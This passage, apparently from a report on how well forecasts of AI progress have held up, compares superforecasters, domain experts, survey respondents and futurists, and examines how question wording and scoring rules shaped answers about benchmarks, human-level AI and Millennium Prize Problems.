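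The 2015 paper examined which traits correlated with accuracy, using more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people. The more accurate forecasters scored higher on reasoning tests, knew more about politics and were more open to evidence against their own views. They also spent longer on each question, revised their forecasts more often and saw forecasting as a skill that takes practice. Within teams, people who commented more were more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.2, which accounts for 4 or 5 percent of the variation in accuracy.

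These findings apply only partly to AI forecasts. All the volunteers had a degree, almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and as a group they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so the traits distinguish good forecasters from other capable people. Frequent revision helps partly because it lets forecasters use fresh news, which someone who answers one survey question about 2050 cannot do.

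### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists made forecasts on the same questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, some extending to 2100. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in groups of only superforecasters or only specialists. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the combined groups debated again and submitted new forecasts.

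The tournament's organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. A prize for being right about 2100 would motivate hardly anyone, so they also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's views much.

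Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and could not revise them during the two or three years that followed. Revising forecasts was one of the habits that had helped good forecasters in politics.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on standard tests, namely MATH (high school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that each group had given to what happened.

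| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each figure as a yes-or-no forecast gives a rough Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. The experts were more accurate, but both groups did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Four outcomes are also a small sample, and all four resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models. The forecasters' misses are therefore closer to one large error than to several independent ones, as with the executives' missed dates for driverless cars.

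Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI, and the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that pull carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where progress was slow, but less accurate on AI.

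The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely participants' scores were spread. Its most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly level with the bottom 3 percent of participants.

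Experts and superforecasters were both much more accurate than people with neither kind of expertise, but the tie between them depends on the mix of questions. The experts would have come out ahead if the tournament had covered only AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters would have if it had covered only hydrogen and carbon capture.

Individually, neither kind of forecaster beat the two baselines of "no change" and "the trend continues". Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favor these baselines. The "no change" baseline's good score can't have come from the AI questions, because AI test results were rising fast. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat "no change", and no evidence that they beat "the trend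 continues".

The organizers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose views on existential risk to believe. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter was not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

Karger and colleagues found that people who were strongly convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence on their own side when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them soon. In the abstract, they present this explanation only as consistent with the data. The extreme forecasts about 2100 may still be correct.

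More results will arrive in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. Relying on one person's judgment makes the question easy to resolve, but it means forecasters had to predict Bostrom's standards as well as progress in AI.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

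Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey that asked about a much shorter period, the year ahead. Its 421 respondents were an unusual group who came mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

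Some respondents also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how often it did. The starting values include results from o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Intervals containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
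| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

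The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, slightly too high on SWE-Bench and far too low on Cybench. On all five benchmarks, and on revenue, the median was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change would have been. It was less accurate than a no-change forecast only on public concern, which respondents expected to rise far more than it did.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the median among people who answered before o3 was below 24 percent, a score AI had already passed when the forecast year began. People who answered after o3 guessed somewhat too high.

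The respondents' worst forecast was for revenue, which came out at nearly double their median estimate, even though few people expected more of AI in 2025 than they did. Epoch AI considered whether they had misread the question, but their written explanations suggest that most hadn't. The survey's starting figure was a few months out of date, and $6.4 billion would have been a better one. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

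Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. That makes a Brier score of 0.26, about as good as always saying 50%. (It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question has no answer.)

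Overall, the intervals look well calibrated. Respondents gave 906 of them, and 702, or 77 percent, contained the answer, against an ideal of 80 percent. But everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome, so the intervals cover only seven events. One more surprise like the revenue figure would have made the group as a whole look overconfident.

Epoch AI also compared the respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better on the five benchmarks, averaging 0.06 against −0.01 on a scale where individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). The early group had generally forecast higher scores, so a fast or slow year might have favored one side, but progress roughly matched the middle of the forecasts. People also disagree about what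 a benchmark proves, so someone can expect scores to rise sharply and still think that machines able to do every job are decades away.

Even the best of these forecasters had trouble predicting a year ahead. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, placed third of the 421. In January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions for that year, giving five of them about an 80 percent chance and the other five about 20 percent. Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's newsletter, found in an August review that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. By then AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might, but it was still nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests. The stated chances imply five successes by the end of December, and the count so far is consistent with that, so the finding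 that progress was faster than predicted is based mostly on how early the successes came.

### Did it help to be close to the technology?

Knowing the field seems to help people forecast what AI can do. The accuracy ranking from the 2022 tournament also appeared in LEAP, the panel of experts and superforecasters that began in 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts from the panel and elsewhere, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less.

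Todd, a member of the panel, was more bullish than most but still greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026. That was well above the average panelist's forecast, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

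Todd isn't a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But most of these numbers are published, so anyone can check them. Todd also reports that the panel's members mostly agreed there would be no large effects on growth or employment by now, and they were right about that. The groups differed much more over capability and revenue than over jobs.

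People close to AI research have also made very large errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that included a question about when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

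In the same winter, the AI Digest respondents predicted the FrontierMath score to within a percentage point. Most of them were less distinguished than the researchers. About 73 percent had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. But the two groups faced very different questions, so this isn't evidence that junior people forecast better. The AI Digest respondents were predicting a test score twelve months away and had recent results to extend, while the researchers were predicting a kind of achievement with no history.

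Nothing in these records compares junior and senior people on the same questions about AI. In the 2016 survey, seniority made little difference to the dates people gave for high-level machine intelligence, but that doesn't show whose dates are better. Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks each had decades of experience in the field, yet Hinton's best-known mistake was expecting too much of AI in radiology, and Brooks's was expecting too little of language models.

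Being close to the research may also help less with predicting how widely a technology will be used than with predicting what it will be able to do. The climate specialists knew far more than the superforecasters about hydrogen and carbon capture, but their forecasts were further off. An expert who follows laboratory results closely may quickly see that something can work without allowing soon enough for cost, permits and customers. That would also fit the radiology predictions, but two figures on hydrogen and carbon capture and a handful of famous remarks aren't enough to establish it.

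### Stakes, prizes and reputations

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from people who care about their score. Executives speaking to investors have other concerns, because a bold date can attract money and staff straight away, while missing it five years later does them little harm. The missed promises about driverless cars are consistent with these incentives, but the executives may have believed their own dates.

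For recent claims about AI itself, the leaders of AI companies were more accurate. Todd concludes that they were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. A threefold delay is still a serious error for anyone planning around the date, but it's much smaller than the errors about cars.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher impression. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Dario Amodei that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes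 true six months late as a miss. The site also picks the most prominent public predictions, so its one-in-five success rate doesn't show how often company leaders are right.

Company leaders see models before anyone else does, which may partly make up for their bias. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an investor in AI, was one of the few people to predict the advances in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was right. A financial interest is still a reason to discount what someone says about timing, and one striking success among many public statements is weak evidence of skill.

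Forecasters can also go wrong by giving too much weight to other people's interests. Many AI Digest respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. The companies published the scores anyway, and Epoch AI considers this mistaken assumption one of two main reasons why the respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low.

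No study in this literature has randomly paid some AI forecasters for accuracy and not others, so the effect of such payments hasn't been measured. The Good Judgment Project produced its superforecasters without them. It paid volunteers $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, however well they did, and accuracy earned them only a place on a leaderboard. On AI questions, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, examined a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The prizes may have made them more careful, but didn't remove the bias that unpaid forecasters show.

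Grading one's own forecasts creates another conflict of interest, though some people resist it. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, described a very rapid rise to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as forecast. Another way of averaging gave 75 or even 84 percent, but they explained why they trusted it less and led with the less flattering number. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75 percent. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

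### Famous futurists

Futurists, who sell predictions, have worse records than any group discussed so far. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions have been checked most closely. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil graded the 2009 list himself in 2010 and counted 86 percent as correct or essentially correct. When the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade the predictions, they rated fewer than half of those for 2009 and about a quarter of those for 2019 as true or weakly true.

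The programmer Dan Luu was stricter still, giving Kurzweil an accuracy score of 7 percent in a 2022 review of well-known futurists. Most of the other futurists did not do much better. The few with good records knew their subject in detail and took their past mistakes seriously. The others tended to explain everything by one big idea, like Tetlock's hedgehogs.

The gap between 86 percent and 7 percent reflects differences in grading as much as Kurzweil's accuracy. The graders didn't all use the same predictions, and many were vague enough for a generous grader and a strict one to disagree. None of the predictions came with a probability. Luu's sample is also a short list of celebrities, and one person chose and graded their predictions, so it can suggest why some futurists do badly but can't test those explanations. A low score also doesn't settle whether Kurzweil is right about the prediction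 people now care about most, that machines will match human intelligence by 2029. He has said this since 1999, when the date seemed eccentric, and it is now close to what several leading AI researchers expect.

### Following the trend

Extending a trend is the forecasting method with the best record. It was part of the 45-minute course that improved political forecasts, and in the 2022 tournament it was at least as accurate as the participants' median forecast. Epoch AI's other explanation for the low Cybench forecasts is that respondents relied on a feeling that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend.

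Applying the rule takes judgment, because someone has to choose the trend. AI progress sped up in 2024. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one, and ended up too low. Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. Low scores on a hard test often grow by multiplication, so going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Anyone who sees a rise of two points and adds two more for the next period will soon be forecasting too low.

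Forecasters can also put too much weight on the latest result. Within a month or so of FrontierMath's release, o3 raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. Epoch AI's own analyst then expected the best score to be clearly above 50 percent by the end of the year and thought 75 percent was reasonable, but it was 40.7 percent. The analyst had sorted the problems by difficulty and assumed that models would move up through the levels in order, but their progress was less orderly.

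Human forecasters have been compared with AI bots as well as trend lines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots in a Metaculus contest in the summer of 2026.

Trends in test scores can mislead readers about how AI performs in ordinary work. Forecasters often extend the trend in AI models' "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such projections with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon projected from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon in the *AI 2027* scenario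 was more than 110 times as long as either company's. Part of the gap exists because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to check the answer, which much real research lacks. But the gap also widened between June and October 2026, as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data grew much more slowly than either the scenario or the benchmark trend implied.

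## How much did the wording of a question change the answer?

Changing the wording moved some answers by decades. In 2023, AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI within 17 years when asked one version of the question, and within 34 years when asked another. Asking about jobs instead of tasks made the forecast date about 70 years later. Wording also affects scoring, because a detail in the question's rules can decide whether a forecast counts as right.

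### Asking for a date or for a probability

Grace and colleagues asked about timing in two ways. In fixed-probability questions, they gave forecasters a probability, such as 50%, and asked within how many years an event had that chance of happening. In fixed-year questions, they gave a period, such as ten years, and asked how likely the event was to happen within it. A forecaster with consistent beliefs would give answers to both types that fit a single curve, with the probability of the event rising as the period lengthens.

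In the 2016 survey, the half of the researchers who gave probabilities generally expected things to take longer than the half who gave dates. The table compares the median answers that AI Impacts published, wherever both halves gave a figure for the same number of years.

| Event | Years from 2016 | Chance, from people who gave dates | Chance, from people who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
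| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| A song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 50% | 27.5% |
| Machines can do an AI researcher's job | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Machines can do a surgeon's job | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| Machines can do a shop assistant's job | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Machines can do a truck driver's job | 10 | 50% | 50% |

The first row exists only because of a typing error. The survey team meant to ask half the respondents for the chance of HLMI within 50 years but wrote 40, which happened to be the median number of years the other half gave for a 50% chance.

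Grace and colleagues' estimate, which adjusts for each person's region, seniority, gender and citations, implies that asking for dates shortened the predicted time to HLMI by about 29 percent. That result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044), but the much larger 2023 survey showed the same effect more strongly, with the 17 and 34 years mentioned above.

The effect is less regular for narrow tasks. On 24 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, both halves gave a median answer for exactly ten years. The people who gave probabilities were less confident on 15 of these, equally confident on five and more confident on four. Levermore checked a sample of ten tasks and objected to AI Impacts' claim that the effect was consistent, since he found it in only five. (One of his five, transcribing speech, actually goes the other way: 65% against 50%.)

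Grace and colleagues knew of earlier research that had found similar differences, but it didn't clearly show which version was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

### Which version was more accurate?

The ten years ended in mid-2026, so the 24 tasks can now be scored both ways. The scores below are this report's own calculation, based on the outcomes given earlier for the tasks in the ten-year table and Levermore's February 2023 verdicts for the others. The rows group the tasks by their chance of success within ten years, as estimated by the people who gave dates.

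| Chance, from people who gave dates | Tasks | Average chance, from people who gave probabilities | Tasks achieved | Brier score, dates | Brier score, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 15 | 42% | 7 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 6 | 51% | 2 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| All | 24 | 40% | 9 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The fixed-year version did better. It also came closer to the actual total of nine successes, implying between nine and ten, while the forecasts given as dates implied about 13.

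The comparison covers only 24 tasks, and nearly all the difference comes from six in the 90% row. The people who gave dates were confident about all six, but only sorting long lists and answering factual questions count as achieved. The other four were telephone banking, StarCraft, laundry, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play.

Several of those verdicts could change. The ones on telephone banking and Atari date from early 2023, and AI voice systems have improved a lot since then. If both tasks are now feasible, the order reverses, and dates score slightly better than probabilities (0.23 against 0.24, where lower is better). If StarCraft and laundry are feasible too, the gap in favor of dates widens, with 0.16 against 0.22.

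The results do suggest that the fixed-probability version may make people overconfident. If we count tasks with no answer at exactly ten years, the people who gave dates put nine tasks at 90% or more by 2026. By the same verdicts, AI had achieved four of the nine. The people who gave probabilities put the average chance for those nine at 57%, which was still too high but much closer. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will, so people look for a plausible year instead of considering what could go wrong.

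These results don't show that fixed-year answers are better for HLMI. Fixed-year answers tend to be later, which made them more accurate for laundry and most of the games but less accurate for the 5 km robot race. For the race, people who gave probabilities said 30%, which scored 0.49, while people who gave dates implied even odds, which scored 0.25 (lower is better). Both versions were far too late on the Putnam mathematics competition. HLMI is the question people care about most, and if it also arrives much earlier than both versions forecast, the fixed-year version will do worse on it despite doing better on these 24 tasks.

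### Every task or every job?

The second effect is larger. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI, which covers every *task*, and others about full automation of labor, which covers every *occupation*. Jobs are made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and HLMI should arrive no earlier than full automation of labor. But in all three surveys, the respondents' combined forecast for HLMI was much earlier.

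| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2016, respondents' median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, while their median estimate for full automation was 0.01%, a thousand times lower. Respondents also expected HLMI to arrive before machines could do the job of an AI researcher, although HLMI surely includes the ability to do AI research.

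Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents could therefore allow for delays from war, economic collapse or a ban on AI research when answering the other question, but not this one. That might explain a few years of the gap, but respondents would need a very gloomy view of the century for it to explain 70 years.

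The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before estimating when all jobs would be automated, respondents gave dates for four particular jobs, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for that too. The HLMI question had no such questions leading up to it. In 2016, among people who gave dates, the median estimate for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years away for the occupation they had named and 90 years away for all jobs. (All jobs can't be automated before the last one is, but these are medians and many people probably rounded.) Their answers about all jobs were thus close to their answers about the hardest job to automate that they could think of. Someone asked about "every task" may picture a very capable computer and miss the obstacles that come to mind after thinking about a priest or a nursery teacher.

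Respondents may also think the questions are about different things. They may see a job as more than its tasks, because it involves responsibility, judgment about what to do next, and other people's trust. Respondents were told to ignore aspects of a job for which being human is an advantage in itself, but some may not have. One of the researchers who run the expert panel LEAP has said that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent.

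No later survey has separated these explanations. That would take an experiment in which some people answered the question about all jobs on its own and others named the hardest task they could think of before answering the HLMI question. The 2022 and 2023 surveys repeated the original design, so they confirm that the gap is real but don't show what causes it.

The 2023 survey also asked a third kind of question, which gives a rough check on the other two. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone had seen half the distance covered in ten years, their answers implied another ten to go. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But this method assumes a constant pace, and it covers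 only each person's own area, so a machine that could do everything might take longer.

Journalists and policymakers usually quote the earlier date. A reader who sees only "2047" can't know that other researchers in the same survey, picked at random, put a very similar event in the next century.

### When does a solved problem count as solved?

Wording can also mislead readers about which event a forecast describes. In August and September 2025, LEAP's organizers asked for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median answers from 277 experts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more, and another quarter said 10% or less.

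By November 2026, AI had helped solve two of the problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who thought the question was about mathematics would call it settled, four years before the 2030 deadline.

It isn't settled under the rules, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. The institute requires publication in an outlet it recognizes, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians, which it judges at its sole discretion (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022). A company's announcement of a result doesn't start the two-year wait. To count for 2030, a solution therefore has to be published by the end of 2028. That looks achievable, but the wait can be longer than two years. It was seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem for which the institute has awarded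 the prize. The same delay after a 2026 publication would lead to 2033.

The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave 2027 only a 2% chance because, under the two-year rule, someone would have had to publish a solution before the end of 2025. The rule mattered less for later dates, and for those he turned to the mathematics. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that the biggest influence on his 40% for 2030 was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be within a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Mayland decided that the remark mostly deserved to be taken seriously, even though it came from a chief executive. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A rival company produced the solution about 20 months after the remark. Mayland's forecast was twice the panel's median, and he suspected that many panelists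 hadn't seen the remark or had put more weight on the Clay rules than he did.

Some panelists had certainly read the rules, because those with low forecasts pointed out that the waiting period made 2027, and perhaps 2030, almost impossible however good AI became. But half the experts still gave 2027 a chance of 10% or more, even though only a few months were left for anyone to publish in time. Many of them must have been forecasting a mathematical breakthrough rather than the institute's approval of one. The median of 20% for 2030 therefore mixes answers to two questions, and the published figures aren't enough to work out how many experts answered each.

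This makes the eventual scores hard to interpret. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". If it does, a panelist who foresaw the 2026 breakthroughs and said 60% will score 0.36, while one who said 1% because they wrongly believed that language models can't do creative mathematics will get a nearly perfect score of 0.0001.

Panelists also interpreted "substantially assist" differently. The organizers' test was whether five specialists in the relevant field would say AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Panelists with high forecasts tended to count any real speedup of human work, while those with low forecasts read the phrase more strictly.

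Metaculus (2024) defines success differently, asking when an AI system "operating independently" will settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. This wording drops the two-year wait but excludes a proof that a mathematician found with AI's help. In June 2026, the question's 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of success before 2030. The similarity to the panel's 20% means little, because an event could satisfy either question without satisfying the other.

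### Asking experts what other experts will say

Some questions have no outside judge like the Clay Institute to settle the answer. To find out how fast its panelists expected AI to advance, the LEAP team described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and condenses years of research into days or weeks. People will disagree in 2030 about which scenario fits best, so the team made the panel the judge. It asked panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

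The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. In its November 2025 report, the team wrote that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

The share of the panel that would choose "rapid" is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compared the question to an election forecast. A forecaster who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may well give that candidate an 80 or 90% chance of winning. In the same way, an expert could be almost sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and also almost sure that progress would not be rapid.

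The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through how far apart the two numbers could be. In a simplified version of the example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the expert expects 85 percent of the panel to say so. If it isn't, 20 percent will say so anyway, because people judge these things differently. The expected share is then

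0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

The organizers score answers by squared error, so this expert's best answer is the expected share, 35%, even though the expert puts the probability at 23%. If they scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. The expected share equals the probability if the whole panel is certain to agree on what happened and to be right. That might hold for a volcanic eruption but is unlikely for "rapid progress".

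Hardly anyone does this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not restate the task at the end. At least one superforecaster later admitted answering a different question. The report's footnote also wrongly describes the question as being about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. If the people who wrote the survey confused the versions, many respondents probably did too.

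The Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report by early December 2025. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't show what people had in mind when they answered, so the 23% is poor evidence of how likely experts thought rapid progress was.

Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute defended asking panelists to predict what the rest of the panel would say. He argued that a stubborn panelist may call progress rapid whatever happens, but can still make a useful prediction of everyone else's answers. The team can also score that prediction in 2030, which it couldn't do with a private belief about "rapid progress". Karger added that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error did not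 undermine the rest of the report. But a prediction about the panel doesn't reveal what the predictor believes about AI. Someone who sees a 50% chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel to recognize it can give the same answer as someone who thinks the panel will vote at random.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers. Panelists who expected less still had to choose "slow", and seeing so much progress described as slow may have raised their expectations. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" did cover anything slower, but the results can't show how many people expected much less.

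The panel has since used a better form of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. That event either happens or doesn't, so the answer is a real probability. But panelists are still forecasting the panel's opinion, so their answers depend partly on how strict they expect each other to be about what counts.

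### What makes an answer usable

Forecasts of timing are easiest to use when they give a probability for a stated year, because anyone can score them when that year arrives. Forecast dates first have to be converted into probabilities, and for eight of the 32 tasks in 2016, none of the median dates was exactly ten years away. But people seem to give later forecasts when asked for probabilities, so a survey should still ask some respondents for dates and publish both results, because an average would hide the difference.

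The question also needs to ask about an event that someone can observe. "At risk" in the 47 percent estimate of automatable jobs doesn't describe such an event at all, and "feasible" in the researcher surveys does so only in part. Levermore suggests asking what AI has publicly done instead of what a lab could do if it tried. That wording would have settled the StarCraft and Angry Birds questions, but it would also make the forecast depend on what labs choose to work on.

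When official recognition comes long after the event, it is better to ask about each separately. The panel could have asked for the chance that AI would produce a proof that specialists accept by 2030, and then for the chance that the Clay Institute would recognize it by then. The first question would measure expectations about AI, and the second would still be settled by a clear ruling. For the scenarios, titotal similarly proposes asking people directly how likely rapid progress is, and then asking what the panel will say.

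Even a question about a well-defined number can be hard to resolve. Another LEAP question asked what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in cars that meet an engineering standard for driving themselves, and gave a starting figure of 0.27 percent for late 2024. Before forecasting, Mayland looked into whether the standard was likely to change and whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would publish their figures as openly as Waymo does. If those companies don't, the question may be impossible to resolve.

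The answer format can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. Bouchard cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. One of the panel's authors thinks this problem is specific to measuring low probabilities and not typical of how wording affects surveys. The respondents were members of the public, and AI researchers may be more consistent, but an extinction estimate is hard to interpret without knowing the answer format.

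Some faults in a question show up only when people try to answer it. The panel's organizers had to drop a question about students' use of AI because so many respondents misunderstood it. Asking a dozen people to explain a question in their own words before the survey goes out would probably catch most such problems, and it would have been an easy way to test the three-and-a-half-page question.

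## Does combining many forecasts make them more accurate?

Combining forecasts usually makes them more accurate, because averaging cancels some of the error when forecasters make different mistakes. Averaging can't remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes, though, and most of the biggest errors about AI have been of that kind.

### Why averaging works

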